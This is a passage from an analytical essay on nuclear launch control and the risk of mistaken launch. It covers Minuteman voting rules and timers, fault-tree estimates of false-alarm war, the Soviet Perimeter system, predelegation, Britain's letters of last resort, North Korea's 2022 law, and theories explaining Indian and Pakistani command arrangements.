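The two-vote rule makes it harder for crews to launch by mistake, but also harder to launch after an attack. Suppose that each of the five centres has an even chance of surviving an attack and voting. At least one will vote in 97% of cases, but at least two will vote in only 81%. Suppose also that each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly sending a launch command. The chance that at least one crew does so is about 1 in 200, but the chance that two or more do is about 1 in 100,000.

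Both results assume that the crews succeed or fail independently. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a review of Minuteman's safety, warns against this assumption because people in similar surroundings may behave alike, and cites aircraft hijackings, which tend to come in spurts. The committee wanted more than two people involved because a single mistake could launch 50 missiles. It was just as sceptical of the tiny launch probabilities that engineers had specified for the equipment. It reasoned that the chance that the engineers had overlooked the worst kind of failure was probably much larger, so "probabilities that small have very little meaning". The same caution applies to any very small value of 1 − m_false.

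The committee also saw a safety reason for being able to interrupt a launch sequence. Crews could fire the missiles one after another, and an interruption could stop the rest if the first one or two were launched by accident. The committee recommended a separate system that would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived and that could also interrupt the sequence.

If an attack destroyed all but one of a squadron's launch centres, a strict two-vote rule would leave the last crew dependent on an aircraft for the second vote. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require a "one-vote timer" setting of at least 30 minutes. The stated purpose is to give crews in other centres time to notice a single launch command and inhibit it. The rules do not state what happens when the timer runs out, but the requirement makes sense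 only if a lone vote then takes effect. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set the minimum at 30 minutes for two versions of the launch equipment and six hours for another.

This is negative control over one step of the launch. Once a crew has voted, the launch goes ahead after a delay unless somebody stops it. The crew still needs an authenticated order before it votes, so the system as a whole remains under positive control.

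The timer works because, if none of the other crews inhibits a launch command, they are probably dead, cut off or content for the launch to proceed. The rules oblige any crew that sees an unauthorised command to start inhibiting it immediately, and the crews have at least half an hour to succeed. Because of this delay, a lone vote could launch missiles that survived an attack but could not get them out of their silos beforehand. In Blair's timetable, crews send their launch signals by minute 22, so a lone vote would take effect at minute 52 or later, more than 20 minutes after the first Russian warheads had landed.

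The Air Force takes precautions when silence would mean less because too few centres can inhibit a launch. In normal conditions, at least two centres must be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If only one can, for example after a cable fault, its crew must erase its launch codes and keep only the inhibit code, or technicians must lock the affected missiles in a safe position. At advanced readiness the lone centre may keep its launch codes, but a second crew must join the first as soon as possible, and both must then authenticate an order before sending a launch command. The Air Force therefore accepts more risk of a mistaken launch when a real attack seems more likely, and the inequality supports this if the crisis really has raised p.

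Another timer controls whether missiles accept commands from an airborne launch centre. Ground crews must keep it from reaching zero until they are authorised to let it run out, which suggests that aircraft would gain the ability to launch the missiles if the ground crews fell silent. Even then, the missiles would launch only if someone on the aircraft sent a command.

### How false alarms accumulate

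The model describes one alarm, but a state may face many false alarms and is unlikely to face more than one all-out attack. If h is 0.98 and m is 0.95, ten false alarms, each serious enough to set a launch in motion, create a 17% chance of at least one mistaken launch under positive control and a 51% chance under negative control. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* likewise notes that the cumulative risk approaches certainty over enough years unless the annual risk falls.

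In 2013 Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They treated false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate. They multiplied the rate of each kind of alarm by the chance that every further failure needed for a launch would also occur, then added the results to get an overall annual rate x. The chance of at least one such launch in a year is 1 − e^(−x). Because many of the inputs were uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

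The alarm rates came from American records for 1977 to 1983. When one sensor system indicated a possible attack, officers called a missile display conference, which happened between 43 and 255 times a year. If another sensor system seemed to confirm the attack, they called a threat assessment conference. They held two of these in each of three years and none in the other four. The last stage is a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. The United States is not publicly known to have held one. The nearest equivalent was in Russia in 1995, when leaders considered a response to a Norwegian scientific rocket and decided not to launch.

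Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence needed to bring an alarm to a leader changes with political tension. In calm periods, the alarm would need support from two kinds of sensor. In a crisis, a single unresolved indication might be enough. Whether officers can resolve it depends on the time available. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) puts the most likely average time for explaining a false alarm at 3.5 minutes. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm remains unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). The most likely American decision time in a crisis is 20.25 minutes for land-based missiles, which leaves about 0.3% of alarms unexplained. For submarine missiles it is 3.25 minutes, which leaves about 40%. At the average American rate for those years, a three-week crisis would contain about eight display conferences.

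The median estimate of the risk was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the mean came from crises. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times lowered the median to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. Keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts would also cut the median from 0.9% to 0.3%, because leaders would have longer to find out that an alarm was false.

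These results depend heavily on how often a leader would launch after a false alarm that reached the last stage. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had only the 1995 case, from which their statistical method gave an average launch probability of one in three. For crises they had no cases, so they allowed any probability from zero to one, with an average of one in two. If orders always get through, h in the simple model would be about 0.67 in calm periods and 0.5 in a crisis, far below 0.98. They acknowledged that such methods are better at giving a range than a best estimate.

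The 37 years they counted without such a war do little to narrow the range, since that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above 8%. Their alarm data were already three decades old, because NORAD had stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s, and they assumed that Russian systems worked much like American ones. For comparison, they cited Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for the failure of deterrence from any cause.

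Later work has used similar methods. A RAND report used fault trees to trace three routes to inadvertent nuclear use and found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method of assessing the risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) covers nuclear war in general. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks the techniques engineers use for nuclear power and spaceflight hold promise here but need significant further research.

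The 2013 fault tree assumes positive control, since a false alarm leads to war only if a leader decides to launch. Under negative control, a false alarm would lead to war if nobody stopped the launch in time. Alarms that officers could not explain within a few minutes would then be the most dangerous, because a leader would have to order a halt while the sensors still indicated an attack.

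## Standing orders, delegation and the Soviet Perimeter system

A government that fears decapitation can leave instructions for what its forces should do afterwards. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and North Korea have all done this, and none of their arrangements fits neatly under positive or negative control. They are easier to classify by who must act for a launch to happen, who can stop it, and what happens if the leadership stops communicating.

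### How Perimeter works

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book by Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, a normal Soviet launch began when the supreme commander, the country's political leader, issued a "preliminary command". This connected the parts of the command system so that a launch order could travel through it, but did not launch any missiles. The order and its codes could follow only after the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. A first strike would have had no such signal, so officers would have had to generate one by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister.

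An attack on Moscow could kill everyone able to start this process. The system therefore allowed a central or reserve command post to launch with its own codes if three conditions held:

- The equipment confirmed that contact with the supreme commander was lost.
- Detectors recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, using seismic signals and other effects.
- The supreme commander had authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand, probably at the same time as he gave the preliminary command.

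Perimeter is meant to get the launch order to the missiles after an attack has cut the cables and wrecked the radio stations. Its command post launches rockets that broadcast the order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their crews. The American Emergency Rocket Communications System also used rockets to broadcast launch orders.

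American intelligence watched a Soviet test on 13 November 1984 and at first saw nothing unusual in it. Blair (1993) reconstructed the test in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes and allowed the station to act on its own. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a heavy missile there. The missile launched from its silo toward a test area in Kamchatka 40 minutes after the command rocket's launch.

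People use "Dead Hand" to mean both the rockets and the arrangement for deciding whether to launch them, and some of the disagreement about Perimeter comes from confusing the two. Everyone agrees that the rockets fly and transmit automatically once launched, but they disagree about what triggers the launch.

### Whether a person has to act

In Blair's account, people did very little once the General Staff had activated the radio station. Electronic devices checked for a break in communications and for nearby nuclear explosions. If they found both, the apparatus automatically formed a launch order and sent it to the rockets. A small team had to be present, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

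The journalist Nicholas Thompson described a larger role for the people in the bunker. For *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), he interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter. Thompson described the sequence in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009). Somebody in the defence ministry switches the system on in a crisis. It checks for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and, if it finds any, tries to contact the ministry. If the ministry answers, the system shuts down. If not, the ability to launch passes to a junior officer in a bunker, bypassing everyone who would normally have to approve.

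These two descriptions may be closer than they look. Both include a crisis activation, sensors, a check for lost contact and a few people underground. They differ over whether the officer who turns the last switch is making a decision. An officer is a safeguard if he is expected to weigh the evidence and may refuse, but is closer to a component if he is following a checklist because the lights have come on. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, with the sensors triggered and his country apparently destroyed. By Thompson's account, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

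Soviet insiders contradict one another more sharply. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), prepared for the Pentagon, collects interviews with former Soviet planners. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told John Hines in December 1992 that a system then in place would automatically launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He said that light, radioactivity and blast pressure together would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was not on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis, but he did not claim that the sensors could distinguish an earthquake from an attack.

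Nine months later Hines put the question to Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry both approved the design, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. According to Hines and colleagues' record of the conversation, the trigger was never built. Surikov said that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had described the automatic system to Hines as operational.

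Andrian Danilevich, a former strategy adviser to the chief of the General Staff, seems to have given both answers in one interview. He first told Hines that the Soviet Union had built a system in which a rocket would signal the automatic use of the remaining weapons after seismic readings had shown a massive strike, and that the Americans had the same thing. Hines objected that in the American system a person had to launch the rocket, and Danilevich agreed. A few minutes later he called automatic retaliation "a dangerous business because automation is automation", and said that the General Staff had rejected the idea because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. The tape that Hines and colleagues transcribed is unclear at one of the most important points.

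Podvig's book suggests how these statements fit together. Under the original plan for Perimeter, the supreme commander could activate it at the first signs of an attack. If the command station then received no order to stop within a set time, the rockets would launch automatically. This is the plainest form of negative control. The planners dropped this plan because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the process once it had started. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* concludes that Perimeter was probably never deployed in this form, and that the rockets need a human order from a central or reserve command post.

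A Communist Party document from 1985 supports this reading. In it, an official complained that too little attention had been given to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the top leadership could activate in a crisis. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), Podvig published the document in 2006. An official would hardly have pressed for such a system in the year Perimeter entered service if Perimeter already was one.

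On balance, a human order seems to have been necessary. Surikov had little reason to disown his invention, and his account agrees with the 1985 document. But the evidence is limited, and the sources are not independent. Podvig's book relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich for its general description of the command system, because almost nothing else was publicly available. The book also leaves open the possibility that the designers reserved a guaranteed launch function for a deep command centre then under construction in the Urals.

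If the automatic version worked as Korobushin and Blair described, even it would not have treated silence alone as proof of an attack. Requiring sensors to record explosions as well makes silence much better evidence, unless a single fault affects both the sensors and the communication links. But this requirement does not help distinguish a full attack from a single detonation that cuts off the capital.

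### Whether it reduced the pressure to launch on warning

Thompson thinks Perimeter made the world safer. Soviet leaders who saw missiles on radar might have had about ten minutes to respond before they died, and the radar might have been wrong. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait for the first explosions, knowing that somebody would retaliate even if they were dead. Thompson therefore thinks its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders rather than American ones.

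This would explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even from its own arms negotiators. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it came into service, knew nothing about it. A secret system does little to deter an enemy, but it can still reassure its owners. Thompson gave KPBS two other explanations for the secrecy, which were Soviet habit and the fear that the United States would find a way to disable or trick the system. Either would explain the secrecy even if Perimeter was not meant to restrain anyone.

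The rejected plan is better evidence for Thompson's view. According to Podvig's book, the plan was meant to guarantee retaliation if the leaders died "while reserving the possibility of the cancellation of the order" after a false signal. A leader who received an uncertain warning would have had an option short of launching. Winnefeld's delayed order, described earlier, would give an American president a similar option. The version that Podvig believes was deployed keeps some of the benefit, because a leader can authorise retaliation in advance and leave the rest to a surviving command post.

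It is harder to tell how much Perimeter changed Soviet behaviour. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that his main objective had been a system able to launch as soon as the sensors detected enemy missiles. Satellites would give about 30 minutes' notice, and radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. Since a decision took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, leaders could deliberate for ten minutes and still launch in time. His colleagues had spent billions of roubles on this capability, and they would have had less reason to do so if Perimeter had convinced them that waiting was safe.

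Surikov was more pessimistic. He said that informed Soviet officials favoured striking first in a crisis because they did not believe their communications, launch systems and missiles could survive an attack and still respond effectively. Perimeter could help by getting an order through, but it could not protect the missiles. Danilevich thought that better warning and faster missiles had made automatic retaliation unnecessary, because there was now time to gather several decision makers. He also expected enough mobile missiles and submarines to survive, since a tenth of the arsenal could cause unacceptable damage.

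So Perimeter could give a Soviet leader a reason to wait, and at least some of its designers intended it to. But there is no good evidence that it replaced launch on warning. The Soviet Union also prepared to launch very quickly, and a frightened leader could have chosen to do that or to wait.

### Perimeter's present status

The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. In November 2020, President Putin announced a command post built to withstand a nuclear attack (The Moscow Times, 2020). In July 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark was a threat and contained no information about how the system works.

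Much more detail appeared in September 2026, when the Sunday Times, the Danish organisation Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center published an investigation of Facility 1335, a bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, based on some 2.5 million Russian documents and public records. According to The Insider's summary, they found about 20,000 tonnes of steel, at least 24 underground chambers, and exits roughly 2.5 kilometres apart. The heaviest construction began in 2018, and purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021.

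The investigators linked the site to Perimeter through the writings of Russian officers. V. G. Khalin, a retired general, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to place Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty there. A colonel wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin added that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

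The investigators called this a revival of the Dead Hand. Podvig accepted that the Russians had built the facility but disagreed that it was a revival, telling The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated". In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) describes the site as part of a system that people call Dead Hand or Perimeter "not quite correctly". He regards Perimeter as a backup communications channel within a larger command system.

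Russian commentators in the same week agreed with Podvig about continuity but did little to settle the question of automation. Yesina (2026), *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System*, published in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, called Perimeter an automatic retaliation system and quoted the American arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who thought that worry about growing American capabilities was behind the modernisation. In Belkin (2026), *Expert Kazakov*, the political commentator Alexander Kazakov insisted that Perimeter runs around the clock and has never been off. In Tyulyubayeva (2026), *Expert Khodaryonok Explains the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System*, the military analyst Mikhail Khodaryonok told the state broadcaster Vesti that Perimeter "will activate" the strategic forces if contact with the leadership is lost after nuclear strikes on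 Russia.

Kazakov's claim and Korobushin's statement that the system was off except in a crisis can both be true. Crews can staff a bunker and test its equipment all year before anyone grants the authority to launch without the leadership. "On combat duty" describes the crews and equipment, so a facility can have that status without being armed to retaliate.

Khalin's phrase deserves more attention than the others because he wrote about the facility repeatedly and in specific terms. But a technical capability to retaliate automatically might mean that the rockets could fire with no human order, or only that the missiles respond to the rockets without their crews, which has been true since the 1980s. The capability also does not show which mode the General Staff would select. The activation threshold matters too, because a system reserved for crises could stay on for a long time if leaders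 define a crisis broadly. Vitalii Kataev, a former party official, told Hines and colleagues that his department had treated the whole of the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and had worked night shifts because of it.

### American predelegation

The United States addressed the risk of decapitation by giving more people the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower approved their use in air defence without his specific consent in 1956, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation. The instructions that followed in 1959, now declassified, let a small group of senior commanders order nuclear strikes when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or his successor. Feaver and Geers took the title of their study from this phrase.

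After a nuclear attack on the United States, a commander could retaliate against the country responsible. He could also use nuclear weapons to defend major American forces under attack abroad or at sea, but not in response to minor incidents. He had to make a reasonable effort to reach the president, and his authority lasted only as long as the emergency that had made it necessary.

The instructions did not require a commander to launch. They had no equivalent of Perimeter's detectors, so a person had to assess the situation, and the danger was that he could misjudge it. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if a communications failure at either end of the line kept him from reaching the president.

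By the late 1960s, commanders were under orders to launch in some circumstances where they had previously only had permission. Notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 describe instructions code-named Furtherance. If the president died or could not be found during an attack on the United States, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson's advisers considered this dangerous, and Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response, let commanders respond against one country without attacking the other, and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

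Blair regarded predelegation as the American counterpart of Perimeter, though it relied less on equipment and more on giving commanders the power to launch. He wrote in 1993 that the typical conditions for using this power were lost communications with national authorities and signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. Podvig describes almost the same conditions for the Soviet system. Blair traced such arrangements up to at least the mid-1980s and presumed that they were still in force. He also reported that the military in both countries held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, so presidential codes could not physically stop a commander who believed he had the authority to launch. Blair (2014) later connected the Soviet preference for machinery with a political culture of centralised control.

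The answers to all three questions are therefore similar for predelegation and Perimeter (as Podvig describes it). A launch requires a surviving officer to act, that officer can decline, and silence from the leadership allows him to act. Perimeter adds a technical check before the officer can act, and it limits the authority to a few command posts instead of spreading it among commanders around the world.

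### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. Each boat keeps its letter in a safe, and the commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and anyone entitled to act for it. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so the public has never learned what any of them contained.

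The full procedure for reaching that conclusion is secret. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that the commander checks for naval signals and, as one of the later tests, listens for BBC Radio 4. Naval signals can stop without an attack if a transmitter or the submarine's receiver breaks down. An innocent explanation is much less likely if a national broadcaster that normally never stops has also been silent for days while other stations can still be heard.

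The commander's missiles are hidden at sea, so he does not have to fire them before an enemy warhead destroys them, as a silo crew might. He can therefore wait at little risk, which gives temporary faults time to clear.

Hennessy and others have described the choices usually put to a prime minister: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. The effect of silence depends on which instruction the letter contains. A letter that leaves the decision to the commander is predelegation. One that orders retaliation is a launch order written months or years earlier by someone who is now probably dead. If the letter forbids retaliation, silence leads to no launch. An enemy cannot know which instruction the letter contains, so the practice provides some deterrence even if the prime minister would never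 retaliate.

In every case people still have to act. The commander himself, not a sensor, must decide that the state no longer exists, and he and his crew must then carry out the instruction. The crew can still prevent a launch by not taking part, although by then the prime minister cannot stop it.

### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea has made its launch rules public in a law on nuclear forces, which its parliament adopted on 8 September 2022 to replace one from 2013. The law gives Kim Jong Un, as president of State Affairs, control of all decisions about nuclear weapons, with a command organisation to assist him. The same article says that if a hostile attack endangers the command and control system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, against the hostile forces, including the source of the provocation and its command.

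The North Korean clause sets a much lower threshold than Perimeter, whose conditions include actual nuclear explosions and a complete loss of contact with the supreme commander. The clause requires only that an attack has endangered the command system, and it does not say that the attack must be nuclear. Another article permits nuclear use if an attack with any kind of weapon on the leadership or the nuclear command organisation has begun or is close. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership with conventional missiles in a war, and these provisions look like a response.

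"Automatically" could mean that officers must carry out the plan without waiting for a further order, much as American commanders were to do under Furtherance, rather than that a machine launches the missiles. No public evidence shows that North Korea has the sensors and links needed for a machine to do so. State media have described a command system called the "nuclear trigger", which the army used in a rocket-launcher drill in April 2024, but units in that drill fired after receiving orders, as one would expect under positive control.

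In September 2023 the parliament also wrote the policy of building up nuclear forces into the constitution. The amendment gave the policy higher legal standing but did not specify how the automatic clause would work. The clause also does not specify who could call off a strike begun on a mistaken report.

The government may gain from leaving all this unclear. It published the clause in English, whereas the Soviet Union hid Perimeter. Whether or not the procedure exists, an enemy planning to kill Kim has to consider that his death might set off the strike that killing him was meant to prevent. But the law alone cannot ensure a launch. If Kim has kept such tight control of the codes and warheads that nobody else can use them, the surviving officers would be legally required to launch but unable to.

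### A graded scale

These cases are easier to compare by how much remains to be decided once the leadership has gone silent. The table runs from arrangements in which silence prevents a launch to those in which silence alone is enough to cause one.

| What silence does | Who must still act | Who can stop a launch | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the weapons unused | A leader or successor, by sending an order | Leaders, by sending nothing | SAC's Fail Safe bombers; a British letter forbidding retaliation |
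| Lets a subordinate decide | A commander or duty officer | That officer, by declining | Eisenhower's predelegation; Perimeter, as Podvig describes it; a British letter leaving the choice to the commander |
| Brings an earlier order into force | Officers who carry it out | Those officers, by disobeying | Furtherance before October 1968; a British letter ordering retaliation; North Korea's law, if people carry it out |
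| Causes a machine to launch if sensors also report nuclear explosions | Nobody, after activation | Anyone able to switch the system off in time | Dead Hand, as Korobushin describes it |
| Causes a machine to launch after a set time | Nobody, after activation | Anyone able to send a halt in time | The rejected plan for Perimeter |

Strictly, negative control covers only the last two rows. An order that takes effect on silence comes close, because the default has changed from holding fire to firing and an officer who does nothing is disobeying. Unlike a machine, the officer can still disobey. Perimeter, as Blair describes it, falls somewhere between the third and fourth rows, depending on how much freedom the small team in the bunker had.

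A system's place on the scale can change within minutes. In peacetime, with no authorisation given, Perimeter belongs in the top row, because losing contact with Moscow would not trigger a launch. It moves down the table when a leader activates it. It should move back up when the crisis ends, but that requires someone to remember to switch it off and be able to do so.

A lower row also doesn't always mean a greater risk of a mistaken launch. The risk depends too on what else must happen before a loss of contact can lead to a launch. Bundy worried about a human commander who could use nuclear weapons after a local battle and a broken telephone line. A machine that waited for several confirmed nuclear explosions might make fewer mistakes than that commander, although nobody could prevent a mistaken launch by reasoning with it.

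## Why states choose different launch controls

A British submarine commander is able to fire nuclear missiles without hearing from London. Until at least the mid-2000s, Indian commanders did not hold complete warheads, because two civilian agencies kept the parts. Both countries are stable democracies whose officers obey civilian governments, so neither democracy nor military discipline can explain the difference. Most theories of such differences concern assertive and delegative control, meaning who is able to launch and when, and do not address what should happen if no order arrives. Bruce Blair is the exception, because he uses Soviet political culture to try to explain why a state would rely on a machine.

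### Time pressure and trust

In the early 1990s, Peter Feaver published a theory of how new nuclear states would handle the always/never dilemma. No new state had tested a nuclear weapon since India in 1974, so he had to reason mostly from American experience. In *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux (2019) sets out the theory and tests it on India, Pakistan and South Africa, using interviews with officials from all three.

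Feaver argues that the faster a state thinks it must fire, the more it gains by letting commanders launch without asking permission. Asking takes time, which gives an enemy a better chance to stop the launch. The pressure to delegate should be greatest on a state with a small arsenal that a nuclear-armed enemy might destroy first.

He argues that delegation is safe only if the officers who receive the weapons can be trusted. Stable relations between civilians and the military should therefore lead to delegative control, because civilians expect their officers to obey. Volatile relations should lead to assertive control, because civilians who fear a coup will keep the weapons to themselves.

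These arguments can conflict. A state such as Pakistan, with a small, exposed arsenal and a history of coups, has good reason both to delegate launch authority and to withhold it. Vipin Narang objected that the theory does not specify which pressure is stronger, or under what circumstances.

### When commanders gain the ability to launch

Arceneaux's classification is based on the idea that states differ mainly in when they hand over the ability to launch. Narang shares this view, but he sat on Arceneaux's dissertation committee, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The table uses Arceneaux's three types.

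| Type | When commanders gain the ability to launch | Weapons in peacetime | Locks | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Assembled and mounted for delivery | Few or none | Accidental or unauthorised use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Separated, but close together | Crews can bypass them | Unintended escalation |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Separated and widely dispersed | Extensive | Decapitation |

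None of these types amounts to negative control, because a commander must still choose to fire.

Arceneaux explains which type a state adopts by asking up to three questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the state faces a conventionally superior enemy, which he defines as one that has decisively stronger non-nuclear forces, is close by, and is separated from the state by terrain an army can cross. A state in that position cannot hold off an invasion with conventional forces, so it threatens to use nuclear weapons early. The threat is more believable if commanders near the front can carry it out.

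He then asks whether the rulers face serious threats at home, such as a coup, a rebellion or mass protests. Rulers who do want the weapons in their own hands, to keep them from rivals and to show who governs. A state with a superior enemy and a secure government should delegate in peacetime, as France did with its short-range weapons during the Cold War. If its government is insecure, it should keep control in peacetime and delegate early in a crisis. An insecure government with no superior enemy should choose assertive control.

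If neither threat is present, the outcome depends on how much autonomy the armed forces have. Arceneaux judges this by who appoints senior commanders, who decides on military reforms and whether officers sit on the bodies that make defence policy. Armed forces tend to want custody of the weapons and fewer locks on them, so Arceneaux expects them to get both where they have a lot of autonomy, as in Britain.

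South Africa under apartheid shows why the order of the questions matters. Its armed forces had considerable autonomy, which on its own would predict delegation. But its leaders feared for their regime's survival and kept the officers out of nuclear decisions. They dismantled the arsenal as the regime neared its end.

Arceneaux counts seven correct predictions out of eight, leaving out North Korea for lack of evidence. But he designed the scheme knowing roughly how most of these states behaved, and he judged for himself whether each enemy was "superior" and each military "autonomous". Predictions about states that had not yet built their command systems would be a harder test.

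### India

India is a difficult case for Feaver's theory. It borders two nuclear-armed enemies, Pakistan and China, and China's arsenal, which Arceneaux put at nearly 300 warheads, was growing. India's armed forces have never tried to seize power. Time pressure and civil-military stability both seem to favor delegation, yet India has kept some of the tightest controls of any nuclear state.

In India, the Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores of the warheads, a defence research agency held the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces had only the aircraft and missiles. In the early years India expected to need up to 72 hours to ready its weapons. Arming the weapons, dispersing them, mounting them for delivery and releasing them to the military are separate steps, and each needs approval from the prime minister's office. If the prime minister dies, authority passes to a designated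 successor. The nuclear forces also have their own chain of command, which keeps a general fighting a conventional battle from turning to nuclear weapons.

India could accept these delays partly because it planned to fire second. In its 2003 doctrine, it promised massive retaliation after a nuclear attack and, in general, no first use. Officials told Arceneaux that they did not see China's conventional forces as a threat to India's existence, since an invasion would have to cross the Himalayas. India also has larger forces than Pakistan. It therefore did not need to threaten an invader with early nuclear use.

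India faces no superior enemy and no serious danger to its regime, so in Arceneaux's scheme its launch controls depend on the military's autonomy, which is very low. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, distrusted an army that had served the British Empire. His government abolished the post of commander-in-chief, and the defence ministry stood between civilian leaders and the officers. Official committees later recommended appointing a single senior officer to coordinate the services, but as late as 2019 political leaders had not appointed one, largely because they feared a unified military. Political leaders had also told officers so little about the nuclear programme that, during a crisis with Pakistan in 1986, commanders were not sure they could deliver a bomb.

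Arceneaux concludes that Feaver's argument about trust fails in India, but that conclusion depends on how "stable" civil-military relations are defined. India has no history of coups, but its politicians feared one, especially after a general took power in Pakistan in 1958. Arun Prakash, a former head of the Indian navy, told Arceneaux that civilians centralised control because access to the weapons would have let officers challenge them. This explanation is very close to Feaver's mechanism. If stability is judged by politicians' fear of the military instead of the number of past coups, India supports Feaver's theory.

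Some of India's newer missiles come in sealed canisters with the warhead already mounted, and its missile submarines have no room to store a weapon's parts separately. Christopher Clary and Narang expect such systems to loosen political control. Arceneaux disagrees, because India still requires a code to arm a weapon and was strengthening its other safeguards. But he also writes that putting warheads on submarines in peacetime would make Pakistan's system more delegative. His two judgments are consistent only if India's codes stop a crew from firing and Pakistan's do not, and nobody has published enough about the Indian locks to settle that.

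### Pakistan

Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after losing a war with India that split the country in two. India's lead in conventional strength has since widened. From 1998 India spent an average of about $44 billion a year on its armed forces and Pakistan about $8 billion. Many of Pakistan's cities and main roads are close to the Indian border. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who helped run arms control policy for Pakistan's nuclear forces, expected India to break through within one or two weeks of fighting.

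In peacetime Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft, and probably stores the warheads' parts separately too. But analysts estimate that they are no more than ten kilometres apart, so crews could assemble the weapons quickly. Each weapon has a code lock, which technical teams at the bases can probably bypass. The National Command Authority (NCA) is the country's top nuclear body, but Khan wrote that the units holding the weapons must be "capable of launch even if orders from the NCA are not received". One headquarters coordinates conventional and nuclear operations, which makes it easier to move from one to the other.

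Arceneaux classes this as conditional control. The Indian threat gives Pakistan a reason to delegate launch ability early, but instability at home is a reason to wait until a crisis. He has good evidence that Pakistan worried about India's army as well as its nuclear weapons. Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran the nuclear organisation until 2013, said that Pakistan developed the short-range Nasr missile because some Indians still saw a gap for a limited conventional war, which he wanted to close.

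The evidence on instability at home is harder to interpret, because Arceneaux uses the term for several different dangers. Pakistan has had four military takeovers, and politicians and generals competed for control of the nuclear programme until the army won in 1993. Since then the main worries have been extremists, theft and disloyal staff. In the best-known breach, the scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad, and Pakistan responded by screening its nuclear personnel every two years. Power struggles and fear of theft are both reasons to centralise control, but so is simple caution. Almost any government would prefer to keep its warheads disassembled in peacetime if it was confident it could assemble them before they were needed.

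Feaver's argument about trust has a different problem in Pakistan, because it assumes that civilians decide how much to entrust to soldiers. The prime minister formally heads the nuclear command, but the army runs it. A general who gives a colonel a launch code has to trust the colonel, but he need not worry that the army will overthrow the civilians.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the two countries. It includes the view that launch controls simply follow from whether a state plans to use nuclear weapons first. Arceneaux considers this the best alternative to his own explanation, although it does not explain why Pakistan waits for a crisis before delegating.

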